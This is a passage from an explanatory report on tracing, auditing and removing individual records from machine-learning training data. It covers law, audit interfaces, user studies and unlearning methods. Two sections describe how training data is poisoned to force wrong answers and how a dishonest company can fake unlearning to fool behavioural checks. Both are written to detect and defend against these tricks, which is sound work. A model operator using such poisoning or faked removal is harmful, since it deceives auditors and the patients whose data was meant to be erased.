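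The FDA also has one rule that applies to individual records. Part 11 of its regulations requires an audit trail for many of the electronic records that manufacturers must keep, noting when somebody created, changed or deleted an entry. If a researcher altered a patient's diagnosis in a clinical study of the detector, the trail would show it. The rule covers records that other FDA regulations require, so it doesn't automatically cover every X-ray in a training set. Still, regulators can demand such histories from medical companies, which have kept them for decades.

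Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024. It would have required developers to give deployers summaries of the kinds of data used in training. Deployers would have had to explain adverse decisions and let people correct wrong data about themselves. The legislature postponed the law to 30 June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Neither version requires a history of individual training records.

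### The duties compared

| Duty | Level of detail required | Who may ask |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10: data governance | Whole datasets: origin, original purpose, preparation, quality | Authorities |
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV: documentation | General description of the data and methods, kept for ten years | Authorities and the bodies that certify products |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26: logs | Events while the system operates, kept for at least six months | Authorities |
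| AI Act, Article 74(12): access to data | The training, validation and test datasets | Market surveillance authorities |
| AI Act, Article 86: explanation | The system's role in one decision and the decision's main elements | The person affected, for most Annex III systems |
| GDPR, Article 15: access to data | One person's data, with labels and any available information on its source, if the controller can identify it | The data subject |
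| GDPR, Article 15, after C-203/22: automated decisions | How the system used one person's data to reach a result | The decision subject |
| Product Liability Directive: disclosure | Relevant evidence that the defendant has, which could include a per-record trace | An injured person, through a court |
| US Regulation B: credit refusals | The principal reasons for one refusal | The applicant |
| US rules on medical devices | Data management for the whole dataset, with audit trails for some individual records | The FDA |

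## What should an audit interface show, and to whom?

An audit interface lets an authorised person ask about a record or a prediction and inspect the evidence for the answer. The law determines who can demand these answers but provides little guidance on what the interface should show, which depends on who is asking. A list of influential records that helps an engineer find a bug may only confuse a patient, and it could reveal another patient's diagnosis.

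### Five people and their queries

The examples below use the pneumonia detector and, for the decision subject, a bank's credit model. All the answers are invented.

| Who asks | Sample query | Useful answer | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data subject | Did you train on my X-ray after I withdrew consent? | "Yes. You withdrew on 2 May. We last trained on your X-ray on 9 May, for version 3.1, with the label 'clear'." | Her own record, after an identity check |
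| Decision subject | Did an error in someone else's record cost me the loan? | "We checked the 50 most influential records against their sources. One default was false. Without it, the model would still refuse you." | The result of the check, without the records |
| Regulator | Did training use data from anyone who had opted out? | "Yes, from 3 of the 412 people who opted out", with log entries and original files | Everything relevant to the investigation, for named inspectors in a closed environment |
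| Deployer | Which of our patients did a faulty version assess? | "Version 3.1 had wrong training labels. You ran it from 4 March to 20 June." | Its own prediction logs and the supplier's fault reports |
| Engineer | Which preparation step gave this record the wrong label? | The row before and after each step, with the code | Pseudonymous records, until the task is finished |

The refused applicant is the hardest to serve, because the evidence consists of other people's records. Someone else has to inspect them for her, and she has to trust that person, so an outside investigator would be a better choice than a bank employee.

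The regulator's query requires both the list of opt-outs and the list of training records, which no patient would have. In the Foresight dispute, one such query could have covered every patient, including those who never thought to ask.

For the deployer's query, the version number is enough to connect the hospital's prediction logs to the company's training logs, so neither organization has to see the other's patient records.

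### One participant's screen

Chen and colleagues built a screen for FG-Trac that lets people look up their own records. In their example, someone submits the pseudonym of a participant in the ADHD-200 brain-scan dataset, along with a key or access token. The system checks the logs against the published commitment, then displays a timeline, how each type of data was used, and a summary of influence.

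The timeline is the most useful part for a layperson. It shows the record's role, the times of logged events, and the last epoch that used the record. A participant who had withdrawn from the study could compare the last logged date with the date of her withdrawal letter. She would learn little from the epoch number, because it would be much the same for everyone in the training set.

The second item is an imaging-to-phenotype attention ratio of 0.53 to 0.47. When the model combined this person's scan with facts such as age and sex, it gave the scan slightly more weight. Chen and colleagues conclude that both types of data contributed meaningfully. A layperson might wrongly conclude that the scan decided 53% of the result. An attention weight describes how the model mixes its inputs, while the scan's effect depends on what the model would have predicted without it. The ratio also appears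 without other participants' ratios for comparison. If everyone's scan gets a weight close to 0.53, the figure gives no information specific to this participant.

The screen also reports a positive influence on 22 people and a negative influence on 36. These 58 people are about a tenth of the 582 in the dataset, so they are probably those held out for testing in one of the ten rounds of cross-validation. A negative score suggests only that training on the participant's record raised the model's error for the other person, but the participant could easily think that her data had harmed 36 people. The count also gives equal weight to tiny and large effects, and some negative scores are normal. In the test on photographs, a picture of a deer had scores of around −1.6 for pictures of frogs, cats and horses, simply because they belonged to other categories.

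A layperson can conclude nothing from the last number, a net influence score of 7486.968, because it has no unit, no maximum and no typical value to compare it with. If it is the sum of the 58 scores, the 22 positive ones must average at least 340. That average can't be meaningfully compared with the deer's highest score, which was about 12, because the two models differ too much. The three decimal places also make the score look more precise than scores for single records are.

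Chen and colleagues report no test of whether people understood the screen. For this participant, a plainer one might look like this:

```
Your record:     training data for 9 models, test data for 1
Last used:       14 May 2025
We used:         brain scan, age, sex
Diagnosis held:  ADHD
Effect on one
other person:    too uncertain to report
To correct this: contact the study office
```

If the logs fail the check against the commitment, FG-Trac warns of possible tampering and withholds them. This protects people from false answers, but an operator could then hide a record's history by corrupting its log. It would be better to show the participant the damaged log with a clear warning and alert the regulator automatically.

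### From a bad prediction to a line of code

Engineers usually start from a prediction that looks wrong. In *PROXAI*, Lazzaro, Guglielmi and colleagues (2026) present an interactive debugging system of the same name that connects influence scores to the history of data preparation. As the preparation script runs, the system compares the data before and after each operation and stores the changes in a graph, down to single rows and values. After training, it uses influence functions or TracIn to find the records that most affected a prediction and traces each one back through the graph.

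In the hospital example, an engineer might ask why the detector missed a new patient's pneumonia. If Omar's mislabelled X-ray was among the most influential records, she could trace its label back to the faulty merge. An influence score alone would direct her to the image without explaining its label.

The published example is simpler and follows a column instead of a record. A developer trains a network on census data to predict income. The network gets 99.8% of the training cases right but only 30.75% of the test cases. PROXAI's chart of the most important columns shows that the network depends far too much on "relationship". The developer selects that column in the graph and asks for the code that encoded it. The code had filled the column from the incomes the network was supposed to predict. Correcting one line raises test accuracy to 82.54%.

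In this example, the system described the faulty step as "Label encoding of the relationship column". That is what the developer intended, and only the code showed what the step actually did. PROXAI also answers questions in ordinary language by retrieving entries from the graph and generating text from them. An auditor should insist on seeing the code and the rows as well as the generated answer.

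Lazzaro and colleagues deliberately chose an obvious failure. A single wrong label would hardly change the test accuracy, so the engineer would have to use the influence ranking to find it, and the paper gives no results for that method. The tool shows its user the data and the code, so it suits engineers and inspectors but not the public.

### Public search tools

Several tools let anyone search the training data of generative models. Am I in The Stack? searches a dataset of openly licensed code in 358 programming languages. Its code on Hugging Face has a menu of dataset versions and a box for a GitHub username. The tool reports whether the dataset includes any of that user's projects.

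Anyone can search BigCode's dataset for any username, which is reasonable for code that programmers made public. But according to BigCode's *The Stack*, the maintainers leave a project out of the next version only after verifying that the person asking owns it. They keep a list of these requests so that the code doesn't return. People who download the dataset must agree to use the latest permitted version, but the search doesn't show a programmer which models have already been trained on her code.

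The Turing Way's *BigCode Case Study* describes two levels of access. Anyone who accepts the terms can download the 6.4 TB of processed data, but only the project's stewards can search the original 102 TB, for example to find out where a piece of code came from. A hospital could divide access the same way, with stricter rules at both levels.

The tool Have I Been Trained? searches LAION-5B, an image dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The dataset contains web addresses instead of pictures, so people can't see what is in it without following the links. Spawning, the company behind the tool, gives this as the reason for making the search visual in *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping*. Some people found sensitive data about themselves, according to The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data*. A stranger could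 have found that data with the same search.

OLMoTrace starts from a model's answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it finds passages of the answer that also appear word for word in the training data of the OLMo language models, which has 4.6 trillion tokens. To make this fast, they sorted every position in the training text by the words that follow it, much like a dictionary. The longest match for any passage is then next to the place where that passage would belong, so one lookup finds it. The search works as follows:

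1. Find the longest matching passage from each point in the answer, and drop any that lie inside a longer match.
2. Multiply together the frequencies of the tokens in each passage, and keep the passages with the lowest results. Two words that each make up one in 10,000 tokens score one in 100 million. Three words that each make up one in 100 score one in a million, so the shorter but rarer phrase ranks higher.
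3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each passage and rank them by their similarity to the whole conversation.

OLMoTrace keeps 23 passages from an average answer of 458 tokens, and the search takes about 4.5 seconds. But Liu and colleagues warn that users shouldn't treat the documents it finds as causes of the answer or as support for it. A phrase may appear in ten documents and owe more to an eleventh that words the same idea differently. Rewording also makes the source harder to find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this by renaming the variables in pieces of code and searching for the originals. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of seven tokens, but on those longer than 15 it fell 30 to 45 percentage points behind a rival method, on a measure of how high the true source ranked.

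Text matching would be even less useful for a pneumonia detector, whose output is a word and a percentage. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their tool makes personal information in the training data easier to find. A version for medical notes would need to hide the matching documents from ordinary users.

### What users want from training data

Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, tested whether ordinary people could use information about training data. They interviewed 17 people about an early design, then showed a revised one to 27 others, nine of whom had machine-learning experience. Each participant read about four imaginary systems and browsed questions and answers about their training data. Two of the datasets were fairly balanced, while the other two, for bail decisions and for recognising facial expressions, had obvious problems such as small samples and uneven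 demographics.

Median trust was 31 for the systems with balanced data and 26.5 for the others, on a scale from 6 to 42. Fairness ratings were 22.5 and 17.5 respectively, on a scale from 4 to 28. Participants therefore noticed the problems, and their machine-learning experience made no significant difference. Four of the nine experts thought that other people would find the information too difficult, but none of the non-experts complained that it was.

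The explanations in Anik and Bunt's study described whole datasets. Two-thirds of the participants considered the demographics the most influential part, but a single record's history would not contain them. The study had no comparison group without explanations, and no participant's own bail or university place was at stake. Five participants trusted the systems more merely because an explanation existed, so even a useless audit screen could reassure some people.

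Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested this danger. Their model predicted that Black men would fail the US bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than if it had predicted that everyone would pass. Each of the 83 participants judged eight candidates with the model's help. One group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction, and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had made the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and three similar candidates from the training data with their real exam results.

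All of the information was correct, but people who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups, and followed it more often when it was wrong. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people noticed a possible problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Nobody fully worked out how the model made its predictions.

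The three similar candidates are much like the list of influential records that an audit interface might show. Correll and colleagues added the candidates and the charts at the same time, so the effect of the candidates alone is unknown. Still, the result is a good reason to test an audit screen on a model with a known fault before putting the screen into use. If people who see more details find the fault less often, the designers should remove some.

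Professionals have different needs. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning, mostly in high-risk fields such as health and recruitment. None had heard of training-data attribution. The developers saw training data as their main way to fix a model, while the people who only used a system at work showed little interest in it. There were only four people in this second group, two of whom used chatbots in human resources. None of the ten took part as a patient or refused applicant, who would have more reason to care.

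In a follow-up survey, 31 developers investigated an error in a bird-recognition app and another in a credit-scoring app. They could choose to see between one and ten training records. In 64% of cases they chose ten, and nobody chose fewer than three. They wanted enough examples to check a theory about the error. The records could be ranked by the effect of removing them, relabelling them or giving them more weight, and the developers had no significant preference among the three. An engineer's screen should therefore offer all three rankings, and group the records instead of presenting the top one as the cause of the error.

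A larger survey, *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026), asked 250 users, 94 builders and 56 people in policy about generative AI. Only 28% of the users said that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders. In all three groups, information about training data was among the features with the widest gap between importance and availability, although 112 of the 400 respondents couldn't say whether their tool provided it. When users imagined asking a chatbot about their health, 44% ranked information about what the system is not suitable for among the three most useful features, up from 12% for an everyday question. A patient may therefore care more about whether a detector suits her case than about the records behind it.

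### Answers that disclose too much

Confirming that someone's record is in a dataset from a psychiatric ward discloses that she was a patient there. (ADHD-200 is less revealing, because it includes people without the disorder.) The interface therefore has to check identity before it answers, and respond to every unauthorised query in the same way. If it displayed "access denied" for people in the dataset and "not found" for everyone else, unauthorised users could work out who was in it.

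A cryptographic proof that a participant's record was in a study creates a risk for her, because an insurer or employer might pressure her to produce it, and she could not deny it as she could a rumour. By default, the interface could tell her whether her record was included and let an independent auditor verify the proof. She would receive a copy only if she asked.

Influence lists expose people who never made a query. FG-Trac's example gives the pseudonyms of the people whom the participant's record helped most. Chen and colleagues note that these people share her diagnostic group; anyone who knows her diagnosis therefore knows theirs too. Because the pseudonyms are plain hashes, an employer with the NHS numbers of 200 staff could hash them in well under a second and look for matches in the list.

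Even if the hash uses a secret key, each person's pseudonym would be the same in every list, so someone with several lists could combine them to learn more about one person. The interface should give each record a new random label for every query and keep the table that links labels to records on a separate system. The FG-Trac paper is unclear about whether its own table, the mapping log, stores raw identities. It states that the log stores none, but the published procedure passes both the raw identifier and the hash to it.

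The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities, published draft guidelines on pseudonymisation and blockchains in 2025. In them, the Board treats pseudonymised data as personal data if someone could link it to a person using additional information. As a general rule, it advises organisations not to store personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles, such as the right to erasure. FG-Trac's design mostly fits this advice, because it publishes only the root of the log and keeps the entries elsewhere. A developer who put each person's hash on the blockchain could not remove it later.

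Even totals can reveal facts about one patient. If the number of X-rays labelled "pneumonia" falls from 300 to 299 after a patient withdraws, anyone who knows who withdrew can work out her diagnosis. Regulators may need exact figures, but a public screen can round them, add noise or leave out small groups. The interface should also limit the number of queries and log who made each one, so that patients can find out who looked at their records.

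### Trade secrets and the burden of asking

Smith and colleagues list competitive advantage, intellectual property and exposure to legal claims among companies' reasons for resisting such access. The first two are sometimes legitimate. A competitor who could request thousands of influence lists might work out where a company bought its data and which types of record it relied on. But fear of legal claims doesn't justify hiding a wrong label from the patient it concerns.

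A company can show Ruth most of what she needs without giving away a valuable secret. The dates on which it used her X-ray, the label it assigned and the model versions involved reveal almost nothing about how the detector works. In the refused applicant's case, an authority or court could inspect the influence list and give her only its finding. A company that still objects should have to identify which item is secret instead of refusing the whole query.

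Even a well-designed interface leaves the work to individuals. Ruth would have to learn that the detector exists, find out who made it, prove her identity, and repeat this for every other company that bought her X-ray. Few people make this kind of effort. By March 2023, individuals had used Have I Been Trained? to opt out just over 40,000 artworks, while platforms and large rights holders had registered more than 79 million, according to Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023).

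Hospitals could do for patients what the platforms did for artists. Ruth's hospital already holds the list that links her to her pseudonym and has a contract with the company. Before each training run, it could send the company the pseudonyms of everyone who has opted out. Afterwards, it could check them against the training log and write only to patients whose records the company used by mistake. A patients' group or regulator could check a sample of the results. Ruth would keep the right to look up her own record, but her protection wouldn't depend on her using that right.

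## What can be done once a record has been traced?

Suppose the hospital's check finds that the company trained its detector on Ruth's X-ray after she had withdrawn consent, and that the faulty merge had labelled her pneumonia "clear". If the label were the only mistake, the company should correct it and keep the X-ray, since a correctly labelled case of pneumonia improves the detector. But because Ruth withdrew consent, the company has to remove the X-ray from its training data. Changing the training data does not change the detector already trained on it, or help the patients whom the detector has already assessed.

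### From the record to the patients

| Step | What the company or hospital needs |
|---|---|
| Correct or erase the record | Row lineage, to find copies and values calculated from it |
| Find the models that used it | A usage log for each training run, and a list of models built on earlier ones |
| Find the affected predictions | A prediction log with model versions, and the stored inputs |
| Retrain or unlearn | The remaining data, the code and, if possible, checkpoints |
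| Notify recipients | A log of who received the data and the models |

Using row lineage, the company would find the second copy of Ruth's X-ray, and the usage log would show that version 3.1 was trained on it. If another hospital has since fine-tuned version 3.1 on its own patients' data, that model has also inherited the effects of the wrong label, and the company could find it only through a list of derived models.

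Ruth's hospital used version 3.1 from 4 March to 20 June. The hospital can run the X-rays from that period through the corrected version and see which results change. Predictions take so little computing that it can rerun every X-ray, without using influence scores to shorten the list. Some results will change only because retraining is partly random, but a radiologist should still look at every X-ray that goes from "clear" to "pneumonia".

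The company must also replace the old detector wherever it is in use. CNIL suggests that developers require customers, by contract if necessary, to run only a regularly updated version, and that they encourage customers to delete earlier ones.

### Starting from a harmful prediction

Often the harm comes first and nobody knows which records caused it. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, deal with poisoning attacks, in which someone plants training records to make a model give a chosen wrong answer. Their method starts from one such answer and works by elimination:

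1. For each training record, calculate a gradient that estimates how the model would change if it unlearned that record.
2. Use the gradients to divide the records into two clusters.
3. Fine-tune the model to forget one cluster, by training it to give every possible answer the same probability on those records while keeping the normal labels for the rest.
4. Repeat the harmful query. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the cluster is innocent and can be set aside.
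5. Divide the remaining records again, and stop when neither cluster can be cleared.

In one attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the loss on the planted answer averaged 0.09, or about 91% confidence. Forgetting a clean cluster lowered the loss to 0.02 (98%), while forgetting a poisoned one raised it to 6.91 (0.1%). This gap is wide enough that the method works without a precise score for any record.

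Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, between 98.4% and 99.8% of the records the method flagged were poisoned, and it found between 96.8% and 99.9% of the poisoned records. In the CIFAR-10 attack, about 5,000 of the 50,000 images were poisoned. The method found roughly 4,945 of them in 11 minutes and wrongly flagged about 25 others. Influence functions found less than 69% of the poisoned images in the same attack, and less than 69% of the images they flagged were poisoned.

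Shan and colleagues attribute the difference to poisoning being a group effect. Each planted record contributes little, but many of them push the model the same way. The method would therefore probably miss a single accidentally mislabelled X-ray, because removing it would hardly change any prediction.

An attacker could also craft a wrong answer that makes the method implicate an innocent supplier's records. Shan and colleagues therefore want reliable provenance data and a human check before anyone is blamed. The method picks out suspicious images, but a per-record trace is needed to show who supplied them.

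Later work extends the idea to distributed training, in which each hospital keeps its own records. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) traces a harmful prediction to the participants who poisoned the model. The paper proves that the method is accurate under a formal definition of poisoning and reports tests on five datasets, including against attacks designed to evade it. A consortium would learn which hospital to question, but that hospital would need its own logs to find the records.

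### Retraining one shard

The surest way to remove a record from a model is to retrain without it. If a detector trains in an hour, the company should retrain it. For larger models, *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method that prepares for deletions before training starts, called SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated). The developer divides the records at random into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions, for example by majority vote. Ruth's record can affect only the model trained on her shard.

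With 20 equal shards, one deletion means retraining on 5% of the data. When several people withdraw, a shard escapes retraining only if every deletion misses it. For $S$ shards and $K$ random deletions, the expected share of shards to retrain is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^K$$

| Deletions | Share of 20 shards to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

Bourtoule and colleagues find that the saving from shards disappears once a batch of deletions exceeds about three times the number of shards. Batching still reduces the total amount of retraining, although the people who asked first have to wait. Handling 20 requests one at a time would mean retraining a shard 20 times, which adds up to about the whole dataset, compared with 64% of it in a batch.

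Dividing each shard into slices saves a little more work. With five slices, for example, the developer trains on the first, saves a checkpoint, continues on the first two together, saves another, and so on. If Ruth's record is in the fourth slice, retraining can start from the checkpoint saved after the third. On average this takes 73% of the work of retraining the whole shard, and with more slices the figure approaches two thirds. Decision trees can't use slices because new data may change the questions at the top of a tree, but *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) confirms that shards alone work for any type of model. A bank could therefore use shards for its credit model.

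Sharding reduces accuracy because each model learns from less data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues removed eight records from a shopping dataset 4.63 times as fast as by full retraining, and 18 photographs of house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder task, removing 39 images was only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining, and the share of images whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model pretrained on public images greatly reduced the loss of accuracy on another dataset, but the deletion guarantee doesn't cover anyone in those public images.

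Splitting the hospital's 1,000 X-rays into 20 shards would leave each model with 50 images, about 15 of them showing pneumonia, which is far too few. Foresight's shards would have 2.85 million patients each, but if a few hundred people opted out between training runs, nearly every model would need retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest putting the people most likely to withdraw into a few small shards. They also warn that this could make predictions less fair, because people whom a system treats badly may be the most likely to withdraw.

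SISA guarantees that the retrained system could equally well have come from training without the record. According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), this guarantee holds when deletion requests don't depend on the model's earlier outputs. A request from a patient who withdraws because a prediction alarmed her doesn't meet that condition. The paper extends the guarantee to such cases with a modified version of SISA that draws each shard independently of the others.

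The developer also has to know which shard holds the record. If the faulty merge put the second copy of Ruth's X-ray in another shard under a new identifier, retraining one shard leaves the copy in use. If a script calculated an average over all patients before the split, her data also reached all 20 models.

### Adjusting the finished model

Influence estimates offer a way to remove a record without retraining. In the three-point regression, a Newton step, which divides the deleted record's gradient by the curvature of the remaining records, gave exactly the change in slope that retraining would produce.

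The step is exact here only because the loss is a simple quadratic. In a logistic regression the curvature changes along the way, so the step leaves a small trace of the deleted record. One approach, which Bourtoule and colleagues describe, hides the trace by adding random noise. The resulting guarantee typically has this form, for any set $T$ of possible models:

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{P(\text{adjusted model is in } T)}{P(\text{retrained model is in } T)} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

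For SISA, $\varepsilon$ is zero. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, no test can shift the odds by more than about 10.5%, so it could raise a 50% chance that the model was adjusted rather than retrained to at most 52.5%.

Such a guarantee applies only to the records the developer identified, and only if the model meets the proof's assumptions. Simple linear models can meet them. For neural networks, this approach needs a base model trained either on public data, which the guarantee doesn't cover, or with differential privacy.

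Many faster methods have no guarantee. *Traceprop*, the system that saves gradients during training, can select the records to remove by their source file and then adjust the model to raise its loss on them. In a sample report, the loss on the removed records rises from 3.23 to 4.79 while test accuracy stays at about 84%. Whether the model has forgotten the records depends on how this loss compares with that of a model that never used them. If that model's loss were 3.5, the adjustment would have gone too far and left a new sign that the records had once been in the training data. Nautiyal calls the correction a heuristic and advises anyone with a strict duty to erase data to also use a method like SISA.

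### Can anyone check that the record is gone?

*SMS* (2025) requires a check to detect the use of the data before unlearning and to find none afterwards. The first requirement matters because if a membership test couldn't find Ruth's X-ray in the original detector, its failure to find it in the new one is no evidence that the X-ray was removed. *SMS* proposes "model seeding", one of a family of methods that plant a detectable signal before or during training, so they can't help with a model that already exists.

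The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) divides checks into those that test a model's behaviour and those that inspect its parameters. Most outsiders can carry out only behavioural checks, and a dishonest company can defeat them. In a method described by Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, the company leaves the model unchanged but keeps a list of the records it has promised to remove. When someone submits a listed record, the system returns the model's answer for an unused record of the same class. It answers every other query normally. In their tests, this defeated behavioural checks 97.7% of the time. An auditor could try slightly altered copies of the image, since the published version recognises only exact matches, but a company could modify it to recognise near matches too.

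Zhou and colleagues propose looking inside the model instead. They run the same records through the old and new models and compare the intermediate values: which units respond, how far each record's representation has moved, which other records lie closest to it, and how well similar records still surround it. The removal passes only if at least two of these measures changed more for the deleted records than for an equal number of retained ones. The check was right 94.9% of the time and rejected 99.8% of the faked removals.

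These figures come from requests to remove 10% of the training data at once. With one deleted X-ray and one retained X-ray for comparison, there are only two ways to assign the labels "deleted" and "retained", so chance could easily explain the result. More retained X-rays would help, but the evidence would still come from one deleted image. The check shows that the model changed around the deleted records, but not that every trace of them is gone. The inspector also needs both the old and new models, and some assurance that doctors use the new one.

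Comparing final parameters won't show whether a record was deleted either, because different data can produce nearly the same model, a problem known as forging. The best evidence is still an exact rerun of training on data the company committed to in advance. SISA makes this check easier, which matters as much as its speed, because an auditor has to rerun only one shard to verify a deletion.

### What removal leaves behind

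A model can still reveal something about Ruth after her record has been removed. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between removing data from a model and suppressing what the model produces. In one of its examples, a developer removes a person's record by fully retraining the model. The retrained model has still learned from similar people, so a user who types in a few facts about the person may get an accurate guess about their health. Similarly, if Foresight were retrained without Ruth's record, it could still predict her next admission from her earlier diagnoses.

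Removing a person's record resolves her complaint if she objected to the use of her data without consent, even if the model can still make inferences from the data of people who did consent. If she fears that the model will disclose her illness, she needs limits on its output or on who can use it.

Output filters leave the record's influence in the model, and they may need to store the information they are meant to block. CNIL accepts filters as a stopgap until the next retraining, and prefers general rules against producing personal data to a list of people who have objected. Such a list can change the model's outputs enough to help someone work out who is on it.

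Bogen and colleagues also doubt that developers can always decide what to remove. A request to delete someone's photographs might cover family pictures or a crowd shot in which she is barely visible. Their paper is about generative models, and the difficulty is smaller for a hospital that labels each scan with one patient's pseudonym. But the same question arises with the letter about Ruth's admission, which her GP copied into the notes.

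### Orders to delete whole models

Regulators sometimes require a company to delete the model itself, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has used it several times. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete face-recognition models developed in whole or in part with its users' biometric data. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had illegally collected from children, and to pay $1.5 million.

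In 2023, the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, after its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The company also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. In 2024, the FTC ordered two sellers of location data, X-Mode and InMarket, to delete past data and the products made from it, unless they obtained people's consent or made the data anonymous.

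Deleting a model takes away what a company gained by breaking the rules, whereas retraining one shard would not. Deletion also requires no proof that any particular record influenced the model. But it would be a disproportionate response to one patient's request, and Bogen and colleagues call it extreme to read the right to erasure as requiring model deletion.

A company that can't trace its data may have to delete more than necessary. Suppose it has trained 12 models over two years from a pool of X-rays supplied by 40 hospitals, and then learns that one hospital had no permission to share its images. With source labels and usage logs, the company might be able to show that only three models used those images. Without the logs, it can't rule out any of the 12. Without source labels, it can't identify the images to remove, so it can't simply retrain from the same pool and may have to start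 again with new data. An exception like the one for X-Mode and InMarket is also useful only to a company that can tell which data it has consent for.

Because such logs would reduce the penalty, a regulator should give much more weight to logs the company committed to before the investigation began.

### When removal is the wrong remedy

Deleting Rite Aid's algorithms did not help the customers whom staff had already followed, searched or accused. Retraining a model also leaves past decisions in place, since it changes only future predictions.

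Suppose a bank refused an applicant a loan because of a false default in a stranger's record. The bank should correct the record, but the applicant also needs someone to reconsider her application and, if she should have been approved, to offer her the loan on the original terms. A loan officer can do that without waiting for a new model. If she has since borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, she has a case for being compensated for the difference. The bank should also look for other applicants whom the same model refused, since most of them will never ask.

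Quick removal could harm Omar, whose pneumonia the detector missed. He needs treatment first, but if he then sues, his expert will want to examine the faulty version, its training data and the wrong labels. The company should stop using that version but keep a sealed copy, with access limited to the dispute. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data needed in legal claims, so a patient's request to delete an X-ray need not destroy Omar's evidence. This reason for keeping the copy lasts only until the claim is over.

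Some records should be kept even though they have a large effect, such as an accurate record of a rare complication from a patient who agreed to its use. If the detector does badly for a group of patients because the data includes too few of them, the company needs to collect more records from that group, since deleting records will not help.

The doctors objected to the purpose of the whole project, so removing some patients' histories from Foresight, however precisely, would not have answered their objection. NHS England had to decide whether the project should continue.
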